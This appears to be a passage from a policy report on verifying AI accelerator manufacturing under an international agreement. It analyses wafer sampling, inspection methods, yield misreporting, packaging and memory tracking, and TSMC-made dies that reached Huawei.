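Inspectors usually focus on the number of chips at which they have a 95% chance of detection. A violator would rarely plan to accept a 95% risk of exposure, so a more useful number may be how many chips it can make at the risk it is willing to take. With a 0.3% sampling fraction, the possibilities are:

| Risk of exposure the state accepts | Diverted wafers | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
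|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 310 | 700 |
| 20% | 74 | 1,300 | 3,100 |
| 50% | 231 | 4,200 | 9,600 |
| 95% | 997 | 18,000 | 41,000 |

A state that would accept only a 5% risk of detection can make about 310 accelerators, less than 2% of the number in the table's last row. Even the 0.05% plan is fairly strong against such a state, since it limits the state to about 1,800 accelerators. This supports the view in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a check can be worthwhile even if violators sometimes evade it, as long as it makes evasion burdensome enough.

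According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation if the state expects to gain less from cheating than from complying. Suppose a state diverts 556 wafers to make 10,000 accelerators and benefits only if inspectors miss every diverted wafer. With a 0.3% sample, the state has an 81% chance of being caught, so cheating is worthwhile only if it would gain more than 4.3 times as much from success as it would lose from being caught. With a 0.05% sample, the chance is 24%, and cheating is worthwhile even if the state would lose three times as much from being caught as it would gain from success.

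How much a state loses by being caught depends on how other states respond. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says nuclear safeguards deter violations through both the likelihood of discovery and the enforcement that follows. If the usual response to a diverted wafer were a diplomatic complaint, a state might accept a 50% risk of being caught for chips it badly wanted. Agreeing on a serious penalty would then do more to deter diversion than sampling more wafers.

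A state may also become more willing to take risks as it gets closer to its goal. *Recursive inspection games* analyses a violator who can cheat several times, with rewards that vary. The most valuable theft may be the one that completes the material for a nuclear bomb. Similarly, a state that needs 10,000 accelerators might have little use for the first 9,000 alone. Its risk of detection is 81% when it starts, but if its first 500 wafers go undetected, the risk from the remaining 56 is only 15%.

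Inspectors won't know how many violations have already succeeded. Under the paper's assumptions, their best strategy is the same whatever that number is. This gives some support for keeping the sampling fraction constant, even at a fab with a long clean record.

Some states may care about avoiding detection only until they have what they need. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA definition that assumes the violator seeks "minimal risk of discovery until at least one such device is manufactured".

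The definition given in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards* treats the diversion as one step in a planned sequence of actions. A state following such a plan for chips would divert a few at a time and avoid attention if it needed years to use them, but would divert them quickly if it needed only weeks.

If a state diverts wafers quickly, the number of accelerators it can make depends less on the sampling fraction than on the time between the first diverted wafer and an effective response. If the response comes 60 days after diversion begins, a state diverting 5,556 wafers a month could make 200,000 accelerators, even if inspectors sampled a diverted wafer on the first day.

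## How do imperfect checks, hidden lots and mixed wafers change the numbers?

Inspectors who recognise only 80% of the diverted wafers they draw need to check 809 wafers a year instead of 647. Sampling whole lots instead of individual wafers would do far more harm. If inspectors took 26 complete lots, or 650 wafers, their chance of catching the same diversion would fall from 95% to about 11%. Mixing hidden dies with legitimate ones on the same wafer would not help the fab avoid detection, and could make the diversion much easier to catch.

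### What inspectors could see on a wafer

The cheapest check, looking at the grid of dies, works well when AI accelerator wafers are falsely labelled as phone processors. Apple's A19 Pro measures 98.6 square millimetres, according to Notebookcheck, so a wafer holds more than ten times as many A19 Pros as reticle-sized dies.

The grid is less helpful if the fab claims to make large chips. The die in Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, measures 750 square millimetres (PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX 5090 die is biggest gaming GPU in years*), so a wafer holds about 70. Inspectors with a measuring microscope could still tell it from a die at the reticle limit. But a fab that planned ahead could give its hidden accelerator exactly the same outline as a declared graphics or server chip.

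Some accelerators also have small dies. AMD's MI355X uses eight compute dies of 110 square millimetres each, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD discloses how the Instinct MI355X doubled per-CU throughput* (2026). On a wafer, these dies would form almost the same grid as phone processors.

Because these compute dies have a higher yield, about 90% at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would supply enough of them for about 65 accelerators instead of 18. A state could then make 100,000 accelerators from about 1,500 of these wafers, and inspectors would have to sample about 2,300 wafers a year for a 95% chance of catching it. The state would still need other wafers for the two larger dies that handle input and output.

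Inspectors therefore need some view of the circuits. An ordinary microscope may not provide one from the front of the wafer, because the top layer is often a regular metal grid that distributes power and hides the circuits below. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, looks through the back instead. Silicon becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, and ordinary camera sensors can detect some light in that range. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit the backs of chips with 1,070 nm lamps, and photographed the lowest layers of wiring without damaging the chips.

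The photographs show memory blocks, data converters and areas of logic, but not individual logic gates. That is probably enough to identify a large accelerator, because it repeats the same processing block over most of its area, while a phone processor contains many different parts. Huang expects the method to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on chips made with processes below 10 nm.

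To use this method on wafers, inspectors would need a brighter lamp or a slightly longer wavelength. Huang photographed finished chips, whose silicon is often thinner than a wafer's. Silicon 0.3 mm thick lets through about 10% of light at 1,000 nm, but an unthinned wafer, at about 0.775 mm, would let through less than 1%. TSMC's A16 process poses a more serious problem because it moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, where the metal would block the view.

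Inspectors also need something to compare the picture with. For a phone processor already on sale, they could buy the phone and photograph the chip inside. An unreleased product would be harder, since its designer would have to show inspectors at least a rough floor plan.

### Comparing circuits with the design file

A scanning electron microscope can show individual gates, but inspectors must destroy the die to use it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such images reveal tampering. One team made ten small changes to the design file of each of four chips, so that the file no longer matched the silicon. To find the differences, the other team milled and etched away the silicon from the back, imaged the exposed layer, and used software to compare every cell (a small standard circuit, such as a logic gate) with the file.

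The second team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, made on a 28 nm process, where the team found seven of the ten changes. With only ten changes to find, that result is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias, the vertical connections between layers. They looked for the 24 changes in which one working cell had replaced another and found them all. They had fewer false alarms than the original analysis on two chips but far more on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

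| Process | Cells on the chip | Replaced cells found by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Replaced cells found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

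Dorschel and colleagues also found that a clever saboteur could avoid detection. Some cells with opposite functions look the same in these images, and the 28 nm chip had five such pairs. By swapping two cells, they designed a processor that would give every program full privileges. They expect the problem to get worse on newer processes.

Errors in comparing a chip with its design file matter a lot for detecting sabotage but very little for detecting diverted wafers. A saboteur needs to change only a few cells, but a fab that prints an accelerator in place of a phone processor changes nearly all of them. A chip made to the declared design might produce a few hundred mismatches, while a substituted one would produce millions. Inspectors who have the right design file should almost never confuse the two.

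The difficulty is that imaging is slow. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, a reticle-sized die would take some 32,000 hours, or nearly four years on one microscope, and the smaller features of a 3 nm chip would probably take longer. But inspectors don't need to image the whole die. Imaging one square millimetre from each of 647 dies would take about 24,000 hours, which could be done with three microscopes in a year.

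Inspectors may find it harder to get the chip's layout file than to image the chip. Puschner and colleagues worked from the final layout, a drawing of every shape on the chip, which a designer would be reluctant to share with foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues consider instead comparing a scanned chip with the code in which engineers first describe its functions, but they list this as an open research problem.

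Other ways of seeing the circuits are less practical. An ordinary X-ray shows the size of a die but little of its pattern, as Huang notes. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports synchrotron X-ray images of a chip's interior with a resolution of 4 nm, but a synchrotron is the size of a building and few exist. Fine infrared scanning is also possible, but *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimates that conventional equipment would take between several hours and tens of days per chip.

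### Missed wafers

Nobody seems to have measured how often inspectors would recognise a diverted wafer, so any figure is an assumption. Let q be the chance that they recognise one they have drawn. Each diverted wafer now escapes with probability 1 − qn/N instead of 1 − n/N, and the sample becomes

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)/q

Inspectors simply divide the old sample by q.

| Diverted wafers recognised | Sample for 100,000 accelerators | Sample for 10,000 accelerators |
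|---|---|---|
| 100% | 647 | 6,449 |
| 95% | 681 | 6,788 |
| 80% | 809 | 8,061 |
| 50% | 1,294 | 12,897 |

Even a check that misses half of all diverted wafers only doubles the number inspectors must sample. A quick, mediocre check can therefore be better than an excellent one if inspectors can apply it to many more wafers. Inspectors who plan for an 85% yield as well as 80% recognition need to sample 1,123 wafers.

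All these figures hold only if each miss is independent of the others. If the fab has found a cover product that the check can't distinguish from an accelerator, inspectors will miss every diverted wafer, however many they draw. If there is a 20% chance that the fab has such a product, a sample of 647 wafers has a 76% chance of catching the diversion, and no larger sample can raise that above 80%.

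Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, study the same problem in nuclear safeguards, where a scale or radiation detector may have a systematic error. They show that a larger sample can make up for the error only if the instrument's own chance of detection is above the inspectors' goal. For example, if the check had a 97% chance of working against the fab's chosen cover, inspectors could restore a 95% overall chance of detection by sampling 839 wafers.

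When an instrument isn't accurate enough, Lu and colleagues add a more accurate one and use it on a smaller sample. Inspectors at a fab could photograph all 647 wafers in infrared and send a random 150 of them for electron microscopy. The microscopy would have a 50% chance of catching a fab that had defeated the infrared check. If there were a 20% chance that the fab had done so, adding microscopy would raise the overall detection probability from 76% to 86%. One microscope could image all 150 wafers if it covered only a square millimetre of each.

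Inspectors could also measure q before relying on it. Someone outside the team would mix known accelerator wafers with ordinary ones, much as Puschner and colleagues did with altered cells. By the rule of three, a team that recognised 60 out of 60 could be 95% confident that its true rate was at least about 95%. The test should include the most deceptive covers the organisers can devise, since a real violator would choose one of those.

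### False alarms

A check that wrongly flags one honest wafer in 1,000 would produce 0.65 false alarms a year with a sample of 647, and about six with a sample of 6,449. Even with the smaller sample, an honest fab would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm each year. The agreement might not last long if each false alarm caused a diplomatic crisis.

A single alarm would also be fairly weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the fab is diverting 5,556 wafers a year, and that inspectors recognise 80% of the diverted wafers they draw. A flagged wafer would then have only about a 43% chance of being a diverted one.

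Inspectors can settle most alarms by checking the other 24 wafers in the lot. If the fab diverted the whole lot, about 19 of the 24 would also set off the alarm. If the first alarm was a random error, there would be only a 2% chance of another false alarm in the lot. This doesn't work for errors that affect a whole product, such as a revised chip that no longer matches the inspectors' reference picture, so inspectors would then need the slower comparison with the design file.

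Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes much longer than confirming a high recognition rate. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 correctly declared wafers without a false alarm. At 647 samples a year, that would take more than four years, so they should run the trial before the agreement takes effect, using a method that leaves the wafers intact.

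### What the plans would cost

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives a median price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, with a likely range of $17,000 to $22,000. If inspectors destroyed all 647 wafers, the loss would be about $13 million a year, and destroying 6,449 would cost $129 million.

They would rarely have to. Electron microscopy needs only one die from each wafer, and a sixtieth of a $20,000 wafer is worth $333.

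| Wafers checked a year | Destroying whole wafers | Destroying one reticle-sized die per wafer | Destroying one phone processor per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 647 | $13 million | $216,000 | $20,000 |
| 3,600 (0.3% of output) | $72 million | $1.2 million | $113,000 |
| 6,449 | $129 million | $2.1 million | $202,000 |
| 60,000 (5% of output) | $1.2 billion | $20 million | $1.9 million |

Infrared photography would destroy nothing, but it would require staff and equipment and cause delay. Inspectors could avoid wasting working dies on electron microscopy by choosing dies that had already failed the fab's tests, since a faulty die has the same layout as a working one. But the fab decides which dies to report as faulty, so it could keep hidden dies out of that group on a wafer with more than one design.

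Wafer prices have been rising. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) predicted a 15% increase at 3 nm in the second half of 2026. 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* reports that TSMC raised some 3 nm prices by up to 15% and plans to add 5% to 10% by early 2027. A fab's customers might also have to order replacements for destroyed wafers, and Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reports a planned premium of 10% to 15% on extra capacity for high-performance chips.

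The starting price is uncertain too. TrendForce cites one report of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and another of $25,000 to $27,000, with 2 nm wafers at around $30,000. At $30,000 each, destroying 647 wafers would still cost only about $19 million.

For comparison, the reference fab's annual output is worth $24 billion at $20,000 a wafer. Whatever the wafer price, the share of output destroyed equals the share sampled, which is 0.054% for the 647-wafer plan. The wafer price understates the customer's loss, because finished chips sell for more than the silicon costs. Even so, money is unlikely to be the main objection to a plan of this size. Chip designers may worry far more about inspectors photographing their circuits.

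### Why inspectors shouldn't take whole lots

Each lot travels through the fab in one sealed carrier. If the fab diverts whole lots, inspectors would make a serious mistake by opening only a few carriers and checking every wafer inside, though this would be convenient.

The reference fab finishes 48,000 lots a year, and making 100,000 accelerators uses about 222 of them. If inspectors sample one wafer from each of 647 different lots, the chance that none of those lots is diverted is about (1 − 222/48,000)<sup>647</sup>, or 5%. If they sample 26 complete lots instead, that chance is about (1 − 222/48,000)<sup>26</sup>, or 89%. The detection probability falls from 95% to 11%, even though inspectors check 650 wafers instead of 647.

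Inspectors learn almost nothing from checking more than one wafer per lot, because all 25 wafers in a diverted lot are accelerator wafers and a legitimate lot contains none. Taking five wafers from each of 129 lots gives only a 45% chance of detection. To reach 95% by checking complete lots, inspectors would have to check all 16,100 wafers in 644 lots.

Spreading the sample works just as well if the fab scatters its diverted wafers. If it puts one in each of 5,556 lots, an inspector who opens a random lot has an 11.6% chance of choosing one of those lots, and then a one-in-25 chance of picking the diverted wafer, or 0.46% per draw, the same as before. The inspector must also choose the wafer's position in the carrier at random.

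The disadvantage is that inspectors would interrupt 647 lots a year instead of 26, though that is still only 1.3% of the total. The fab could let the other 24 wafers in each lot continue while inspectors examined one, provided it kept those wafers on site in case of an alarm.

### Mixing hidden dies with legitimate ones

A fab might also try to hide accelerator dies among legitimate dies on the same wafer. Suppose hidden dies fill 10 of the 60 sites on each of these wafers, and a declared server chip of the same size fills the other 50. Making 100,000 accelerators takes the same number of hidden dies as before, so the fab must spread them over 33,336 wafers (2.8% of its output) instead of 5,556.

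Suppose inspectors check one random die on each sampled wafer. Each wafer has a 2.8% chance of being mixed, and a die picked from a mixed wafer has a one-in-six chance of being hidden. The chance of finding a hidden die is therefore again 0.46% per wafer, so inspectors still need about 647 wafers. Mixing gives the fab no advantage as long as inspectors choose the die at random.

If inspectors look at every die on each sampled wafer, mixing makes the fab much easier to catch. They need 107 wafers for a 95% chance of drawing a mixed one, or 108 by the IAEA's approximation. Checking five random dies per wafer would be a reasonable compromise. On a mixed wafer, those five have a 61% chance of including at least one of the ten hidden dies, so inspectors would need about 176 wafers for the same 95% chance.

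Nuclear inspectors have more trouble with this tactic than chip inspectors do, because a thief who takes a little material from each of many containers may leave losses too small for a scale to detect. Lu and colleagues calculate that a loss smaller than roughly the instrument's standard error will go unnoticed. A die is either a server chip or an accelerator, so spreading hidden dies thinly doesn't make any one of them harder to recognise.

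Mixing would also be expensive for the fab. A mask for a reticle-sized die has room for only one design. To print two designs on the same wafer, the fab would have to change masks partway through each of dozens of layers, or send the wafer through the lithography machine twice per layer. This extra work would use some of the fab's most expensive machines, on six times as many wafers as in a simple diversion. Etching and deposition affect the whole wafer at once, so both designs would also need the same layers. The MI355X's compute die has 17 metal layers, according to Tom's Hardware, so any phone processor printed beside it would need 17 as well.

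Small dies avoid the extra exposures. At least six dies of 110 square millimetres fit within the reticle limit, so a single mask could hold five phone processors and one hidden accelerator die. But every wafer printed with that mask would contain about a hundred hidden dies, and inspectors could find them by comparing the dies on one wafer with each other, without a design file.

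## Which undeclared chips would wafer sampling miss altogether?

Sampling from the fab's wafer list would miss unlisted wafers, extra wafers of an accelerator the fab may lawfully make, and working dies that the fab reports as faulty. Misreported yield is probably the easiest of these to overlook. If 60,000 of the reference fab's 100,000 monthly wafers are declared accelerators, underreporting yield by one percentage point would, without making any entry on the wafer list false, free enough dies for 216,000 undeclared accelerators a year.

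The estimates so far assume that each diverted wafer is on the list and looks wrong when an inspector examines it. If either assumption is false, a larger sample doesn't help.

### Wafers that are not on the list

Sampling the wafers a fab lists would miss any accelerators made on unlisted ones. If the fab listed 1.2 million wafers and made another 5,556, enough for 100,000 accelerators, inspectors could check every listed wafer and find nothing wrong. The fab would need only a little spare machine time. At the 96.6% utilisation that S&P Global reported for TSMC, a fab that finishes 1.2 million wafers a year has room for about 42,000 more, enough for about 760,000 accelerators.

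Inspectors can avoid this problem by sampling from the building instead of the list. They would pick a storage position at random, open the carrier there, and look up its wafers in the records. Off-list wafers would make up 0.46% of those in the building, so checking 650 wafers a year, almost the same sample as before, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one off-list wafer. But inspectors must choose carriers by physical location, because the fab's software could never fetch a carrier that isn't in its records.

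Inspectors must also be able to reach every place where wafers could be. Otherwise, a fab could process the extra wafers in a part of the building that inspectors never see. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests checking a fab's layout against its declared design to find secret rooms, and searching for undeclared chip-making machines.

### More of a permitted design

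A fab that lawfully makes accelerators can also make extra, undeclared ones. Chip security specialists call this overbuilding. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) describes it as a commercial fraud in which a foundry makes surplus copies of a client's chip without the client's knowledge and sells them on the grey market.

Suppose the fab starts 60,463 accelerator wafers a month instead of 60,000 and lists them all correctly. An inspector who draws one of the extra 463 will find that it matches the records. The violation happens later, when the fab registers 1.08 million accelerators that month and keeps about 8,300 more without registering them.

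Inspectors could find the discrepancy by comparing the number of accelerator wafers on the list with the number of accelerators registered. The fab might reply that the missing accelerators are still at the packaging plant. That would be plausible after one month, when the gap would be 8,300 accelerators, or less than six hours of output, but by the end of the year the gap would be almost three days of output. The fab could more plausibly claim that some of the dies didn't work.

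The designer's order book provides another check if the designer is in a different country from the fab and has no reason to help the fab. This check works less well when the customer is also lying, as with the TSMC-made chips that reached Huawei.

### One percentage point of yield

The 60,000 accelerator wafers have 3.6 million die sites. At the reference yield of 60%, 2.16 million dies work each month. If the fab reports 59%, it can keep 36,000 working dies, enough for 18,000 accelerators a month. It only has to understate its yield by 0.46 percentage points to reach the goal of 100,000 accelerators a year.

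The loophole grows as the fab makes more lawful accelerators. If accelerators accounted for 86% of its wafers, as Chiam and colleagues expect at TSMC's 3 nm node in 2027, one percentage point of yield would equal about 310,000 accelerators a year.

Monitoring a production line shows how many wafers come off it, but not how many of the dies work. Shavit therefore seems too optimistic in suggesting that it may be relatively straightforward to determine how many cutting-edge AI chips the world makes. Shavit's reasons are that fewer than two dozen facilities could make these chips in 2023 and that inspectors could monitor the production lines.

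Inspectors could measure the yield themselves by testing every die on a random set of wafers. This would take a large sample, because they would be estimating a percentage instead of looking for a single violation. To have a 95% chance of detecting that the true yield is 60% and not 59.54%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need to test about 120,000 dies, or 2,000 wafers. Faulty dies usually cluster on particular wafers, which would make the required sample even larger.

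Retesting dies that the fab has rejected would be much more efficient. If the fab reports a yield of 59.54%, it rejects 40.46% of its dies, and about one in 87 of those rejects works. Testing 261 randomly chosen rejects would give a 95% chance of finding at least one working die. The fab would have to commit to a map of good and bad dies on each wafer before learning which dies the inspectors would test, and the inspectors would need test equipment they trust.

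This check has a weakness because "faulty" has no fixed meaning, and a state could use dies that a customer would refuse. Suppose 5% of all dies are unacceptable to customers but usable by the state. The fab could honestly reject them and keep accurate test records, and the state would still have 180,000 usable dies a month, enough for more than a million accelerators a year.

So inspectors must also make sure that rejected dies are destroyed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a suitable rule for finished chips, requiring states to treat defective ones as functional until the international body certifies their destruction. Baker suggests having inspectors or cameras watch chips that are due for destruction, or storing the chips until they are obsolete.

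Applying the rule to dies would mean destroying 1.44 million a month, or only about 2.2 tonnes of silicon. The 16,700 dies a month that the state needs for its 100,000 accelerators weigh about 26 kg. An industrial scale could detect that much missing from 2.2 tonnes, but the fab could make up the weight with other scrap, so someone would have to check what goes into the crusher.

Chip designers have also tried to solve this problem with electronic locks. Each chip stays locked until the designer sends a key, so the designer can count the chips in use by counting keys. *COMA* (Zamiri Azar, Farahmand and colleagues, 2019) points out that some of these schemes unlock chips before the fab tests them, so the fab can report a falsely low yield and ask for more keys. It also describes a later scheme that lets the fab test chips while they are still locked, so the designer can send keys only for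 chips that pass. A working die that the fab reported as faulty would then stay locked and be unusable.

This protects a designer against a dishonest fab, but it doesn't protect other countries against a state that controls both the designer and the fab, since that state could give itself the keys.

### What the counts at the fab would catch

Baker's three checks, on machines, purchased materials and exits, could all reveal wafers missing from the list. None would reveal an understated yield, because in that case the fab reports the correct number of wafers. They also would not reveal overbuilding if the extra wafers are on the list.

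Inspectors need a count with a standard error of at most about 1,700 wafers, or 0.14% of annual output, to have a 95% chance of noticing 5,556 extra wafers (0.46% of output) with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Outside estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer output in each quarter of 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis.

A meter on a lithography machine can count exactly how many times wafers pass through it. Converting that count into finished wafers is harder because fabs also run test wafers, scrap some wafers partway through, and strip and reprint defective layers. If a fab normally reprints 2% of its layers, an increase to 2.5% would add about as many passes as making 5,556 hidden wafers.

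Meters would be much more useful if they read the identification code on each wafer. Inspectors could then look for codes that aren't on the list instead of interpreting a small difference between two totals. The fab could put a listed code on a second wafer, but the meters might then record the same code in two places at once.

Electricity use, which Baker suggests as an alternative, would be a poor substitute. Much of a fab's power goes to pumps, air handling and cooling, which run whether or not the fab makes a few more wafers. An extra 0.46% of output would therefore raise consumption by less than 0.46%, and a hot week could easily raise it by more than that.

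Blank wafers are the easiest material to count because each finished wafer starts as one blank. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists silicon wafers among the inputs that states could restrict, and restricting them would also create sales records. But a state needs only 5,556 extra blanks, or 222 boxes of 25. It could buy them before the agreement starts or take them from an older fab that uses the same size of wafer. So inspectors would have to track blanks across the whole country and check existing stocks, including the wafers that fabs buy for testing.

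Chemicals and gases would be even less useful. The amount a fab uses per wafer depends on the product and on how often machines need cleaning, so it probably varies by more than 0.46%.

At a steady rate, the fab would have to get 107 hidden wafers out of the building each week. A finished wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a week's worth would weigh less than 14 kg. The missile inspectors whom Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent only had to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but inspectors at a fab would have to check cars and luggage too.

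They would also have to scan the wafers inside about 920 legitimate carriers a week and compare the codes with the list. This check could be very accurate for declared shipments, so the quality of exit monitoring would depend mainly on whether wafers could leave by another route.

A check at the fab's gate also can't detect what happens to wafers after they leave. Shavit therefore proposes a chain of custody, in which inspectors can verify every step in the transport of wafers and, later, dies. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible. Tracking them after the fab matters because the plants that cut up wafers and package dies are less concentrated than the fabs.

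### Packaging and memory

However a fab hides its dies, the state has to package them before it can use them. Packaging the reference accelerator requires CoWoS or a similar process, plus eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates this kind of packaging and that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory.

The 100,000 hidden accelerators would need about 7,500 packaging wafers and 800,000 memory stacks. At 192 gigabytes per accelerator, as in the B200, the stacks would hold 19.2 million gigabytes. Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 a gigabyte in an estimate for an older generation of this memory. At that price, the memory would cost about $230 million to $290 million.

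Published figures for packaging capacity vary. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, more than Epoch AI expects. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market rumours for the following year.

| Supply | Annual amount | Needed for 100,000 accelerators | Share |
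|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab's wafers | 1.2 million | 5,556 | 0.46% |
| World's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, 2025 | 3.8 million | 5,556 | 0.15% |
| TSMC packaging wafers, 2025 | About 600,000 | 7,500 | 1.2% |
| TSMC packaging wafers, at Epoch AI's rate for the end of 2026 | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 7,500 | 0.6–0.7% |
| TSMC packaging wafers, at AsiaAI.FYI's rate for the end of 2026 | 1.6 million | 7,500 | 0.5% |
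| TSMC packaging wafers, at the rate rumoured for 2027 | 2.4 million | 7,500 | 0.3% |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | $35 billion | $230–290 million | 0.7–0.8% |
| High-bandwidth memory, at the rate of late 2025 | $45 billion | $230–290 million | 0.5–0.6% |

The hidden accelerators would therefore take up about the same share of current packaging and memory supply as of the reference fab's wafers. The comparison is more favourable to inspectors if they have to watch every advanced fab in the world, because the accelerators' share of packaging is then three to five times their share of wafers. That ratio was about eight in 2025 and is falling as TSMC adds packaging capacity.

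The main reason to check CoWoS packaging is that few chips other than AI accelerators go through it. The four largest AI chip designers use most of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, although Epoch AI's more detailed methodology puts their share of packaging in 2025 at 87% instead of over 90%. A fab can record an accelerator wafer as phone processors, but phone processors don't normally go through CoWoS or use this memory. Nearly every package that leaves the plant should therefore be in the register of accelerators, and inspectors could give each one a serial number instead of relying on a sample.

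A packaging plant could also understate its yield, but it has much less room to do so. Fewer than 2% of packages fail, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). The 60,000 declared wafers a month supply about 13 million accelerators a year, so the plant could hide 100,000 of them by reporting a yield of 97.2% instead of 98%. More than a quarter of the packages it reported as failed would then work. Inspectors who tested ten of those packages at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one working accelerator, whereas at the fab they would need to test 261 rejected dies for the same chance.

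Inspectors need access to the plant for this, because market data are too coarse. Epoch AI can't attribute 13% of the 2025 packaging supply to the four designers. That share is roughly 83,000 wafers, enough for 1.1 million reference accelerators. Epoch AI says it could include smaller designers, unused capacity and errors in its estimates. There may be an innocent explanation for all of it, but it is large enough to hide a diversion of eleven times the goal quantity.

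Packaging is also spreading to more sites. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that independent packaging companies are expanding and that Intel has a competing process. Inspectors who covered only TSMC's plants would miss a growing share of the world's accelerators.

A state might also build a secret packaging line. The line would need to process only about 625 wafers a month, far fewer than a fab has to process to be worth building. For now, a shortage of equipment would delay it. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, from Tom's Hardware, puts equipment delivery times at up to eight months in October 2026. A state could avoid this problem by making a chip like Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which needs neither CoWoS nor high-bandwidth memory.

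A manufacturer could also falsely record high-bandwidth memory as standard memory, but it would have to give up much more standard memory than the high-bandwidth memory it gained. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as standard memory, so secretly making 19.2 million gigabytes of it would mean making nearly 58 million fewer gigabytes of standard memory.

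Stockpiling memory before the agreement begins would be easier, and companies have already done this on a large scale. Epoch AI couldn't attribute 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024 to the four designers, and it links this to reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of American export controls. It cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone. If those were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks, as Epoch AI assumes, they held almost six times as much memory as 100,000 B200s need, although it was an older and slower type. Inspectors who began counting memory only when the agreement took effect would miss any stacks a state had already stockpiled.

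## What do the numbers say about the chips TSMC made that reached Huawei?

TSMC made roughly 50,000 wafers of AI dies that reached Huawei despite US export controls. If those wafers were 2.6% of TSMC's 7 nm output at the time, a random sample of 116 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. But an inspector who compared that wafer with TSMC's records would have found nothing wrong, because it matched the customer's order.

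In the reference case, a fab lies to inspectors. Here, a customer apparently lied to the fab.

### The order and the teardown

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020, so TSMC could not legally make its Ascend accelerators. In October 2024, the chip analysis company TechInsights found that TSMC had made a main compute die in two of them, the Ascend 910B and 910C. The House Select Committee on China (2026) says Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies, buying about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products and then diverting them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied any link with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024.

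Estimates of how many TSMC-made chips reached Huawei have grown a great deal. In the month of the discovery, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported "thousands of leading edge wafers" and described this as a small amount compared with Huawei's supply from SMIC. By March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was reporting more than 2 million dies, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Six months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the total above 2.9 million dies.

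The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. That is more accelerators than the highest of the four goal quantities, although each is much slower than a B200. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put Huawei's Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025. Together, those shipments would take about 2 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million.

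Huawei would have struggled to get 2.9 million working dies from SMIC. CSIS's sources put SMIC's 7 nm yield at around 20% and its capacity at 20,000 wafers a month. If a wafer holds 82 of these dies, SMIC would have needed about 177,000 wafers to make that many, or nearly nine months of its entire 7 nm output.

In January 2025, the US government added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. TSMC could also face a $1 billion penalty, which the House Select Committee on China still called "potential" in August 2026.

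### From dies to wafers

The published estimates are in dies or dollars, so converting them to wafers requires assuming a die area and a yield. If the die measures 650 square millimetres, about three quarters of the reticle limit, the usual formula gives 82 whole dies per wafer. The reference yield of 60% is for a larger die, and at the same defect density this one would yield about 68%. Each wafer would therefore supply about 56 working dies.

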